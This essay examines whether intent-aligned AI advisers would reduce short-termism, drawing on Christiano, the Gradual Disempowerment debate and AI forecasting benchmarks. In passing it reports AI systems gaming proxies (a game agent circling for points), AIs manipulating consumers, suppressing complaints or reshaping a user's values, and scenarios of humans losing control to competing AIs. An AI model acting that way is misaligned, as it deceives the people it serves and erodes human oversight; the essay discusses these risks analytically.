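# Would intent-aligned AI advisers cure short-termism?

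## What intent alignment, short-termism and proxies are

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person it serves wants it to do. Short-termism is choosing a smaller early gain over a later one that is larger by the chooser's own longer-run standard. Some people hope that AI advisers which serve their users faithfully and forecast well would show firms, voters and officials what they lose by making short-term choices, and that people would then choose differently. These advisers make forecasts and give advice, but the person or body they serve, called the principal, makes the decision. A principal may be a saver, a manager, a voter or a legislature.

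Suppose a firm runs a chemical plant, and in March its quarterly earnings look likely to fall short of target. The plant's manager can meet the target by putting off $2 million of work on pumps and valves. If she does, the pumps will fail in three years, and repairs and lost output will cost the firm $10 million in all. The firm is in effect borrowing $2 million and paying back $10 million three years later. That is an interest rate of about 71 percent a year, which few firms would accept from a bank.

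### Intent alignment

Most of this discussion uses a definition from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The post uses only the word "aligned", but by 2021, in an interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano was calling this property "intent alignment".

Christiano compares an intent-aligned AI with a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may misread an instruction, or know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, and still count as aligned. If the assistant buys apples, thinking the employer likes them, when the employer actually prefers oranges, Christiano calls this aligned behavior because the assistant was trying to do what the employer wanted. The definition concerns only motives, so more knowledge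 makes an assistant better but not more aligned. An adviser could therefore be perfectly aligned and still forecast badly, and the hope that AI advisers would cure short-termism depends on their being both aligned and good at forecasting.

Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, and that "what H wants" is the more troublesome half. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI might follow, namely a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behavior reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, or some set of moral values. Suppose the plant manager asks for $2 million of savings by the end of March. An AI that follows her instruction puts the pumps on the list. One that follows her intention, which presumably includes keeping the plant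 working, lists them with a warning. One that studies her past behavior may notice that she has put off repairs three years running and conclude that she prefers to. Gabriel objects to relying on revealed preferences because people often prefer things that harm them, sometimes because they discount the future very steeply. A similar objection applies to intentions, since a person can form them irrationally or on bad information.

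An intent-aligned AI can therefore serve a wish that its user will regret. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) imagine someone who asks an assistant to help them be more productive at work. The assistant works out that the person would get more done if they cared less about friends, family, sports and art, so it sets out to make them care less. The thought experiment is extreme, but this kind of conflict within a person is fairly common.

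Time makes the ambiguity worse. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes people as having layers of preferences over different time horizons, so an AI fitted to their preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. In March the manager wants to hit the target, though she also wants the plant to keep running over the next ten years. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that people can easily reconstruct an intention afterwards. Once the pumps have failed, the manager may sincerely say that she always wanted them maintained. The paper proposes specifying the intention in advance and judging the AI against it.

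Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI also tries to ask questions when its operator would want it to, weighing how important the decision is, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying it would be to ask. With $10 million at stake, a competent aligned adviser would surely bring up the pumps before counting them as a saving. But if the manager hears the warning and tells it to go ahead, the definition gives the adviser no ground for overruling her.

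### Proxies

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal. Quarterly earnings are a proxy for a firm's value, and reported crimes are a proxy for crime. People use proxies because the goal itself is slow or hard to observe, and a decent proxy often moves with its goal. But when someone tries hard to maximize the proxy, it can stop tracking the goal. Gabriel retells the case of an artificial agent that learned to play the computer game CoastRunners by maximizing its score. It went in circles, scored very well and never finished the race.

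The first part of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how the same thing could happen to a society. I can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. But trial and error won't help Bob figure out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. To help him with that, I have to understand what I am doing and why it should turn out well. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals they can measure over short periods and how well they can pursue goals they can't. This would add to institutions' existing bias toward the measurable ones.

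The post applies this to several institutions. Companies raise their profits, eventually mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Advisers manipulate investors who want to do good with their money into thinking that they have. For a while people notice these failures and respond with better measures and ad hoc restrictions. Christiano thinks this repair work eventually also becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and is then itself done by trial and error towards an easily measured objective.

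Christiano presents all this as what may happen if people *fail* to solve intent alignment, so his post is not a forecast about obedient AI. But part of the worry also applies to obedient AI, because people chase proxies too. If the board pays the plant manager according to quarterly earnings, she may want her adviser to raise them, and a faithful adviser will find her more savings than she could have found alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole economies and states. It argues that where a social system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AIs may follow those rewards more effectively than people did, and that methods of aligning each AI with its designers' intentions are "not sufficient" to prevent this. The paper is mainly about AI that replaces human labor and judgment, rather than AI that only gives advice,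 and its argument is more conceptual than empirical. The plant manager example requires only an adviser that is loyal to someone with the wrong target, so it doesn't depend on the paper's full thesis.

### Short-termism

*Corporate Short-Termism*, a review of the management literature by Wiersema, Koo and colleagues, defines short-termism as a managerial preference for the short term that undermines the firm's own long-term interests. This makes short-termism a kind of error or failure by the firm's own standard, and the same test works for a saver or a voter. Two other things look much like short-termism from the outside.

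One is a considered preference for the present. The World Economic Forum's *Is short-termism always bad?* (2018) describes a model in which firms with good growth prospects do best by investing for the long term and firms with poor prospects do best by concentrating on the short term. A slow-growing firm that copied its faster rivals might destroy value. Rhee, in *Corporate Short-Termism and Intertemporal Choice*, uses the theory of asset valuation to reach a compatible result, that a short-term strategy beats a long-term one if it is profitable enough. Rhee calls any short-term strategy short-termism, and so concludes that short-termism can be efficient. On Wiersema and colleagues' definition, the efficient cases don't count as short-termism. If the chemical firm means to close its plant in two years, the plant will shut before the pumps fail, and the manager is right to leave them alone.

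An individual's impatient choice is also weak evidence of short-termism until we know what the person wanted on reflection. In *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) describe a person who chooses ice cream over kale for today but kale over ice cream for tomorrow. They call this pattern "present-focused preferences" and avoid the more common word "bias", which would prejudge the behavior as a mistake. Different mechanisms can produce the pattern, including a sensible response to a real risk that the other party will never deliver the later reward.

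People also confuse short-termism with harm to others. In Project Syndicate's *Is Stock-Market Short-Termism Really Behind Climate Change?*, the law professor Mark Roe distinguishes *when* a corporation pays from *who* pays. A firm that dumps effluent into a river because it thinks nobody will catch it, or that no rule forbids it, expects never to pay in full. Its managers could look ahead fifty years and find no loss to the firm. Roe thinks most of the corporate contribution to climate change is of this kind, and compares it with driving a car. Motorists drive because it is convenient and because one trip adds very little to the damage. A fuel tax would change their behavior, but urging them to value the long term would do little or nothing. Giving a polluter a forecast has the same weakness, because the losses it describes fall on other people.

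A single decision can involve both problems. If a neglected valve at the chemical plant injures a worker and the firm bears only part of the loss, the firm has harmed itself by that part and the worker by the rest. The same distinction applies to people not yet born. John and MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* uses "short-termism" broadly enough to include a government's neglect of generations centuries away. A voter who neglects those generations despite caring about them is short-termist in the narrow sense, but one who doesn't care about them has made no mistake by the voter's own standards.

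### Three causes of a short-term choice

John and MacAskill trace political short-termism to what people in politics know, what motivates them and the institutions around them. A similar division applies to a single decision. The manager who puts off work on the pumps may not know what the delay will cost. She may know and put the present first anyway. Or she may know, but her pay or her superiors may reward her for ignoring the cost or leave her no choice. With a perfect forecast, provided free and in good time, she would know that the pumps will fail in three years, at a cost of $10 million.

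If she did not know, the forecast can be enough to change her decision. Perhaps she had guessed that waiting would cost $1 million, so putting off $2 million of work looked like a saving. The forecast shows that waiting will cost $10 million in three years, which is worth about $7.5 million today at a discount rate of 10 percent. Delay would therefore leave the firm $5.5 million worse off, so she orders the work. John and MacAskill point out that people rationally discount future benefits when they are unsure of them, and that better information should reduce this kind of discounting. AI advisers offer the most hope in this case, but even a perfect forecast helps only if the cost is legible to her, meaning that she can see it, understand it and trust it.

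Suppose instead that she knew all along. In January she planned to stop the line for repairs in March. In March she moved the repairs to June, and in June she will move them again. Economists usually call this present bias, an extra weight on the immediate present that makes people abandon their own plans. She learns nothing new from the forecast, but it may still help by making the consequences of delay more vivid. It may help more if it covers her own conduct as well as the pumps. If she learns in January that she will back out in March, she could sign a repair contract that is expensive to cancel. It is unclear how many people would do this. Ericson and Laibson say it is still an open question in their field why people underestimate their own procrastination and why they will usually pay so little to bind themselves to a plan.

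The remaining cause has a real-life counterpart in *Cutting costs so often leads to cutting corners*, where Kay recalls a conversation with a senior executive of a newly privatized British water company. The executive explained that most of the staff were there to prevent problems or fix them. He said the company could sack nearly everyone and profits would soar for a while. He predicted repeated efficiency savings, applauded by analysts and regulators, followed by one or more big failures, and he hoped to have retired by then. Kay adds that the prediction came true on the railways rather than in water. This is one anecdote, told from memory, but the executive plainly foresaw the failures.

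If the plant manager were in his position, her bonus would depend on the March figures and she would expect to change jobs in two years. A perfect forecast that the pumps will fail in the third year would give her no reason to repair them. It might even make her more willing to put off the repairs. When she thought the pumps might last anywhere from one year to five, she risked being in charge when they broke, and the forecast would remove that risk.

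Outside pressure can push a manager in the same direction even when she has no bonus at stake. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel recall that eBay's share price fell 22 percent when the company missed analysts' estimate for one quarter by a penny. A manager who expects a fall like that may cut the maintenance knowing the consequences.

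Under this cause, it matters whom the adviser serves, because a forecast helps only if it reaches people who can change the manager's reward and have reason to. An adviser loyal to the manager helps her meet her target and collect her bonus. The board or the shareholders, given the same forecast, could protect the maintenance budget or rewrite the bonus, and they have reason to, because the $10 million is theirs. If investors as a group believed the forecast, they would mark the shares down in March, and the cut would no longer look like good news.

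These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside, because each ends in a skipped repair and a met target. Caskey and Ozel compared companies' earnings with their injury records and found injury rates roughly 12 percent higher in firms that met or just beat analysts' expectations than in others. In those firms, cuts in discretionary spending and higher output per worker were both associated with more injuries. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?* also mentions reduced spending on preventative maintenance. Caskey and Ozel think managers lose sight of safety because the costs of an injury are "opaque and indirect" while the earnings target is immediate and clear. The link is weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and in firms that depend on government contracts, which a poor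 safety record can put at risk. They argue that the cost of an injury is harder to overlook in these settings. But an injury is also likely to cost the firm more there, so managers who understood the risk and weighed it against the target would produce the same pattern in the data. A good forecast of injury risk should reduce injuries if Caskey and Ozel are right, but might do very little if managers already knew the risk.

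## The argument that aligned advisers would end short-termism

AI advisers might also reduce short-termism among managers who already know its consequences. Incentives such as the plant manager's bonus reward short-term choices, and the people who design those incentives might change them if they saw a forecast of the consequences.

At its strongest, the argument has six premises:

1. AI makes forecasts of a decision's long-run effects accurate, and cheap enough for everyday use.
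2. Advisers tell their principals what they forecast, including the bad news.
3. The forecast survives dispute, so an opponent with another AI cannot simply bury it.
4. People ask for the forecast and believe it.
5. It reaches someone who would lose from the short-term choice and who cares, on reflection, about the loss.
6. That person can prevent the loss, either alone or by agreement with others.

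If all six hold, the person makes the long-term choice, or gets whoever is in charge to make it.

Forecasts already cost much less than they used to. Scott Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes AI systems that research a question at length and return a probability. They are named after superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and by July 2026 Alexander thought the best systems were about as good as the best humans. He asked one whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It put the chance at 7 percent and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars, so only a few institutions hire them, for a few very important questions. At $8 a question, the plant manager could ask about every pump on her list.

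Much of the second premise follows from intent alignment, since an adviser trying to do what its principal wants will normally pass on bad news the principal would want to hear. Intent alignment also helps with the sixth premise. Someone who learns that the present course ends badly can ask what would prevent it, and the adviser can propose a contract, a vote or a treaty. Paul Christiano has made a version of this argument about companies. He argues that if AIs run firms faithfully for their shareholders, they will notice when events are going badly for people in the long run and coordinate to stop it.

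The argument needs all six premises to hold. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six held would be only about 53 percent. An optimist can answer that more than one person can act on a forecast, so the board may act on one that the manager ignores.

### The exchange over *Gradual Disempowerment*

The fullest dispute about these premises concerns the loss of human power, a larger danger than neglected pumps. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI replaces human labor and thinking, people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover. In the online discussion that followed in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that people with aligned AIs would see this coming. He argued that they would ask their AIs what different ways of running a company or a government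 would lead to, and would choose another way if one would cost humans all their power.

Greenblatt's argument assumes less than it may seem to. It would still apply if people let AI run their organizations, as long as they asked for advice at some point. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that very powerful people would ask for none until their organizations had already deceived them. The argument also doesn't depend on cooperation, because shareholders and board members who want to keep their power will each vote selfishly to keep it. Greenblatt makes a possible exception for problems that people can solve only by coordinating, and admits that the argument is not airtight, since in principle everyone could seek power separately and end up with almost none.

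One objection to premise 6 was that powerful people are less free than it assumes. Chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they nominally direct, and get money and status in return, so a leader might hear the forecast, believe it and still be unable to act on it. Another objection to the same premise was based on competition. An organization that waits days for humans to think will lose to one whose AIs decide in seconds, and leaders who turn down an advantage to keep humans in control will struggle to stay leaders.

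One commenter illustrates the point about competition with a simple model. Two teams of humans and AIs, A and B, compete for a week, and only the stronger team survives. A's humans tell their AI to get the team as much power as it can. B's humans give the same order, but on the condition that they stay in charge. The commenter predicts that A will survive but its humans will no longer be in power, and that B will lose even though its humans saw this danger and tried to avoid it.

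Greenblatt asked why only one team should survive, and then changed the model so that A and B are two AI companies. A cares only that AIs descended from its own have power, while B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every gap equally likely. If alignment is solved, B's AI can compete exactly as A's does and let the humans decide later how to use the resources it gains. Meanwhile it has to keep the humans alive, which Greenblatt thinks would take a tiny fraction of its resources. Even if the winner takes everything, B has almost a 50 percent chance of winning.

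The result is worse if alignment is unsolved. Suppose B stops for a month to work on it. B now wins only if it began more than a month ahead (probability 2/6) and the work succeeds (probability 1/2), so its chance of winning is 1/6. Greenblatt agrees that this is a bad outcome but blames unsolved alignment and A's indifference to human control, rather than the gradual process in the paper.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether safety sets B back once or continually. Suppose B falls 1 percent further behind A every week because its humans keep checking their AI's work. After a year B has about 59 percent of A's power, and after five years about 7 percent. If B loses the 1 percent only once, it keeps 99 percent. Greenblatt expects something like a one-time loss. The commenter who proposed the two teams expects the loss to recur, because it is risky to trust even a perfectly aligned AI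 without strong assurance, and good assurance takes a lot of resources. I think this is a real weakness in Greenblatt's answer, because B's humans need to *know* that their AI is aligned, which is harder than having an aligned one.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, sides with Greenblatt and goes further on premise 6. It argues that national leaders and the heads of AI companies will want truthful AI, will be able to get it and will learn from it that they are about to lose their power. It predicts that they will coordinate easily, because there are few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep one bargain in order to get the next. It acknowledges that every human might lose power even with alignment solved, but its guess is that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused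 by misaligned AI.

One of the paper's co-authors was less sure about coordination. In a comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of the paper, they asked whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. Or the cleverer ones might rush to commit to threats first, while the less clever ones refused any complicated deal for fear of a trap. The co-author called this an empirical question and did not claim to know the answer. So far the exchange has rested on models and analogies like these.

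### Keeping power and choosing well

Even if Greenblatt is right that some people will keep their power, they may not choose well for the long run. Greenblatt never claims that they will, and accepts that very few people may end up with power, that people may not think carefully about how to use vast resources, and that they may defer to AIs too little. Greenblatt also allows that the natural world might be mostly destroyed while humans remained in control through their AI representatives.

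People are also unusually willing to act on the danger of losing power. The loss is large, it falls on the person deciding, and most powerful people already care about it a great deal, so premise 5 holds almost automatically. With ordinary short-termism, premise 5 often fails. The plant manager expects to have changed jobs by the time the pumps fail, and a senator may have retired by the time a debt falls due. Suppose the senator asks an adviser how to keep her seat, and it correctly forecasts that a debt-funded tax cut will work. She takes the advice and stays in power, but the public finances get worse, so a good forecast from a loyal adviser has increased short-termism.

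People could also choose well and still give up power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are so selfish, closed-minded and incompetent that failing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. A person who agreed might deliberately choose an arrangement that Greenblatt's power-seekers would reject.

The two claims also differ in how many people have to listen to their advisers. Some humans can keep power even if most people ignore theirs. One participant in the discussion roughly estimated that if only 1 percent of people listened, human control over the future might fall by a factor of 100, but the loss would happen once, and the people who listened could help the others do better.

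Another participant replied that solving many long-run problems requires nearly everyone's cooperation. If half the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty against careless AI development and the other half think the idea is stupid, the AI race will continue. Similarly, if half of a government's officials early in the Covid-19 pandemic ask their AIs how to avoid outlawing tests for the virus, while the other half ask how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment, testing may well stay illegal. The second group's AIs are still intent-aligned, but their principals asked a narrower question, so premise 4 failed before there was any forecast to believe or reject. The same participant suggested that wisdom obeys something like a conservation law, in that an AI that satisfies people's preferences will not create wisdom they lack.

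### A representative for everyone

Greenblatt turned the argument into a proposal in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). The "intelligence curse" is the idea, from *The Intelligence Curse*, that once AI and capital matter far more than people's work, powerful actors will have reason to break the social contract. Greenblatt wrote the post in about an hour and a half and calls its recommendations quick guesses.

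Greenblatt recommends giving every person an AI representative that is aligned to that person and can compete with other people's AIs. It would advise the person and act on their behalf. It could invest their savings as well as a rich person's AI would, and notice when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. Greenblatt thinks this would resolve most of the worry about disempowerment if it happened early enough, though it is unclear whether good representatives would arrive in time. To make that more likely, Greenblatt also proposes requiring AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that those firms could compete to serve users faithfully.

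In the part of the proposal most relevant to short-termism, Greenblatt says that advisers should point out when people seem to be making a mistake by their own preferences or might change their minds on reflection. Such an adviser would raise the issue with a manager who keeps postponing pump repairs from one quarter to the next. But Greenblatt adds that people could opt out of this sort of advice, and such a manager might be especially likely to do so.

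Several readers doubted that the representatives would be equally strong. One imagined being represented by GPT-4, a model from 2023, while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a much better one, and expected the weaker AI to agree with whatever the government wanted. Kulveit (2025) develops this objection in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Companies now have to rely on human brains, so one person can sometimes outsmart a large company. Once thinking runs on computers, a company can buy more and better thinking than its customers can. Its AIs can also share plans easily, while the AIs of a million individuals serve a million different sets of goals. Kulveit still thinks representatives would help somewhat, but also wants a state committed to empowering its citizens.

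This objection is to premise 3, because a stronger AI may win the argument whether or not it is right, and to premise 6, because it may also win the negotiation. Kulveit admits that it is unclear how much strength matters, and had to cut experiments on bargaining between AIs to almost nothing for lack of money. A reader of the post replied that representatives with shared values might coordinate much better than human negotiators do.

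Differences in power between AI advisers should matter most for short-termism where someone profits from another person's mistake. A saver deciding how much to put aside needs an adviser that is right about her retirement, but it needn't be as powerful as her bank's AI. But if the bank earns more when she borrows, it has a reason to use its AI to talk her out of her own adviser's recommendation.

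One reader of Greenblatt's post doubted premise 2, because a government could require every representative to put the government's laws first and then rewrite those laws. Another replied that governments and companies are not a single bloc, and that some factions would defend the system while others tried to corrupt it. The first reader also asked what a representative could do for a worker who had no hope of competing with robots. Even with perfect advice, the worker would have nothing to bargain with, so premise 6 would fail.

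Another comment pointed out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, already publishes something like the report an oracle would write. It describes the consequences of climate change in detail, yet coordinated action still falls short. A participant in the earlier discussion thought the IPCC was less gloomy about the world's present course than such comparisons suggest. But the comment's main point still holds, because governments have had the forecast for decades.

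The lesson of the climate case depends on why governments have done too little. Most of the benefit of one country's emissions cuts goes to others, as with Roe's motorists, so its leaders may fully believe the IPCC's reports and still prefer that other countries make the cuts. If that is the reason, the comparison is evidence against premises 5 and 6 but little evidence about whether people believe forecasts. The comment also gives a second explanation, closer to short-termism in the strict sense, which is that political systems are slow, open to capture by short-term interests and often unable to pass unpopular measures. More accurate reports would solve neither problem. Cheap AI forecasts might still help with decisions the IPCC doesn't cover, such as whether a town should raise its sea wall, because the people paying for it are largely those at risk of flooding.

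### Whether people would listen

Alexander's discussion of premise 4 gives some reasons to expect people to trust an AI forecaster more than a human one. Many people think a human who gives a candidate an 11 percent chance is being falsely precise, but they may accept the same number from a machine because science fiction has taught them that machines think that way. A familiar brand of AI is also easier to cite than a group of superforecasters, whose record somebody first has to explain. And people may be a little less likely to suspect a machine of bias.

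Alexander nevertheless doubts that the public will listen. Governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and it isn't obvious why adding an AI to the experts would change this. People also ignore the good advice they have. Every day Alexander sees intelligent people who know technology well, including some who build or invest in AI, post opinions that a brief conversation with an AI would show to be false.

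*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic about leaders, but it also describes a way this could get worse. Competition rewards people for handing more and more to slightly misaligned AIs. These people start saying they don't care what happens in twenty years, because this justifies what they are doing, and they choose AIs that play down the risks. If they only say it, they are short-termist and premise 4 has failed. If they come to mean it, premise 5 has failed, because they no longer have a longer-term standard that an adviser could appeal to.

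Alexander is only somewhat hopeful, and expects any improvement to be slow. Experts made some very bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and the public came to trust expertise less. If AIs make some very good calls over the next decade, people may get used to relying on them, and trust in expertise may return to roughly its 1990s level. This seems plausible for elections and share prices, where a forecaster can build a record in a few years. A forecast about 2040 can't be checked until 2040, so people would have to extend their trust from short-range questions to long-range ones.

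Alexander found this hard to do. Two AI forecasters estimated a 1 percent and a 2.2 percent chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centers are doing. Alexander's movement had recently put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. Alexander rejected the forecasts, arguing that the question was too different from the ones AI forecasters had proved good at, then conceded that this was "a bad look" in an essay about other people's stubbornness.

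The excuse is fair. It amounts to doubting premise 1 for strange, long-range questions, and Alexander notes that AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting AI before. But forecasters have had little chance to practice on the subject of almost any long-run forecast, so almost anyone who dislikes such a forecast can make the same excuse, as the plant manager could by saying that her pumps are unusual.

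Alexander may not have needed the excuse, since it was possible to believe the AIs' 1 percent estimate and still support the treaty. The AIs estimated how likely the treaty was, not how much a campaign would add to its chances. If the campaign raised those chances from half a percent to 1 percent, and the treaty would prevent a catastrophe, the money could be very well spent.

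## How well AI forecasts the long-run effects of a decision

To advise on a decision, an AI must estimate what each choice would lead to, sometimes many years later. Most tests of AI forecasters involve the easier task of predicting whether an event will happen in the next few weeks or months. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best humans on such questions. There is much less evidence on how well AI predicts the effects of choices or makes long-range forecasts, and some of that evidence is discouraging.

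### How forecasts are scored

Forecasters usually score answers to yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. Suppose the plant manager asks her adviser how likely each of three pumps is to fail this year. It answers 90, 20 and 50 percent, and the first and third pumps fail. If a failure counts as 1 and a survival as 0, the squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 and (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Their average, 0.10, is the adviser's Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

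This way of scoring rewards honesty. If a pump has a 70 percent chance of failing, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 100 percent can expect a worse score of 0.30.

A Brier score of 0.10 is hard to interpret at a glance, so ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, converts the score to an index from 0 to 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give the formula in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. The square root of 0.10 is about 0.316, so the adviser's index is about 68, compared with 50 for a forecaster who always answers 50 percent.

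Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. Someone would match the superforecasters' score by giving a probability of about 69 percent to everything that happened and 31 percent to everything that didn't. The index isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right, since someone who gave 51 percent to every event that happened and 49 percent to every event that didn't would lean the right way on every question and score only 51. Forecasts that score about 69 are much better than guessing, but a manager who relied on them would still be surprised fairly often.

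### How an AI forecasting system works

The top system on ForecastBench in July 2026 came from the company Cassi AI. To forecast whether a pump will fail before 2030, for example, a system of this type first breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how long pumps of that make usually last and how hard the plant runs them. It writes search queries, retrieves documents and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model analyzes their reasoning and produces the final probability.

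Bot builders have learned a good deal about which steps improve forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a survey of people who entered bots in its fall 2025 tournament. The winners' bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others, and 86 percent of the winners combined several forecasts. The most successful entrants were also much more likely to have their bots calculate a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before.

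Many builders also adjust a bot's final probabilities to match its track record. If events to which it gave 90 percent have happened only 80 percent of the time, they lower its future 90s toward 80. Metaculus found that this kind of correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Search matters far more. In one live test, a system's Brier score was 3.6 times worse without it. The plant manager's adviser would therefore need the firm's own maintenance records, since the web has no information about her pumps.

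### Parity with superforecasters

In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026 the institute had announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so a gap like this would be unsurprising if the two were equally accurate. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

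Half the questions on ForecastBench come from data series. One example is whether riots in the Philippines will be more frequent over the coming months than over the past year. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay if an event happens and the prices serve as probabilities.

Metaculus runs a separate contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points a question on Metaculus's scale. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts their latest lead at 0.26 points. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93 percent of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

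Some experienced forecasters have changed their minds about AI. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his view also has some support from the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest between humans and AIs, which a bot was leading in late August.

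The main objection to the ForecastBench result is that its human scores are old. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and the AIs have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its point about teams is fair. The Metaculus contest doesn't rely on old scores, because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. The two groups nearly tied, which makes it unlikely that the AIs are still far behind.

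Another objection is that AIs may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows its entrants a recent price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, correlated at 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the prices they were shown and found that 442 did significantly worse. None demonstrably beat the prices after correction for the number of tests.

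Copying the market price probably doesn't explain Cassi's result, though. Dominus calculates that an entrant who only submitted the price would score 70.9 on the index for market questions. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 4.7 points higher, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points higher. Dominus thinks it is fair to test these two on their own because other people had singled them out beforehand, and both beat the price on that test.

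The objection matters more for advice than for the contest, since there is no prediction market for the plant manager's pumps. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which can't search for news, scored 68.1 on market questions when given the market price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50 percent. The questions built from data series are a better guide to her case, because an AI has past numbers to work from and no market forecast to copy. On those questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in the institute's preliminary results in July.

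### Conditional and causal forecasts

A manager deciding whether to repair a pump needs to know how much the repair would change the risk of failure. She could have a perfect forecast of whether the pump will fail and still not know this.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome Y given that an event X happens, written P(Y | X). A causal forecast estimates the difference a choice makes, so it needs the probability of Y if someone *makes* X happen, written P(Y | do(X)). These probabilities can differ greatly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer may be yes because a bad economy under a Republican president helps the Democrats win and then continues into 2027.

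In a hypothetical example, the next two years could go in 100 equally likely ways, and the election has no effect on the economy.

| Economy in 2026 | Winner | Cases | Bad economy in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Democrats | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Bad | Republicans | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Good | Democrats | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Good | Republicans | 30 | 6 (20%) |

The Democrats win in 60 cases, and the economy is bad in 2027 in 32 of them (53 percent). The Republicans win in 40 cases, and the economy is bad in 2027 in 13 of them (about 33 percent). Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter would be wrong to take the 20-point difference as the effect of voting Democratic, because the true effect is zero.

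The same mistake could make postponing repairs look safe. If the manager usually postpones repairs on pumps that sound healthy, her records will show that those pumps fail less often than the ones she repairs. An adviser that concluded from this that postponing repairs prevents failures would encourage her to postpone more.

The remedy is to compare cases that share the same background facts. In the table, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is the same for both parties once the 2026 economy is held fixed. Alexander suggests that AIs could do this on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no background facts make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human forecaster to work through but manageable for an AI. At least one company already tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method also depends on someone thinking of the right facts. If nobody recorded which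 pumps sounded healthy, adding combinations of other facts won't necessarily fix the error.

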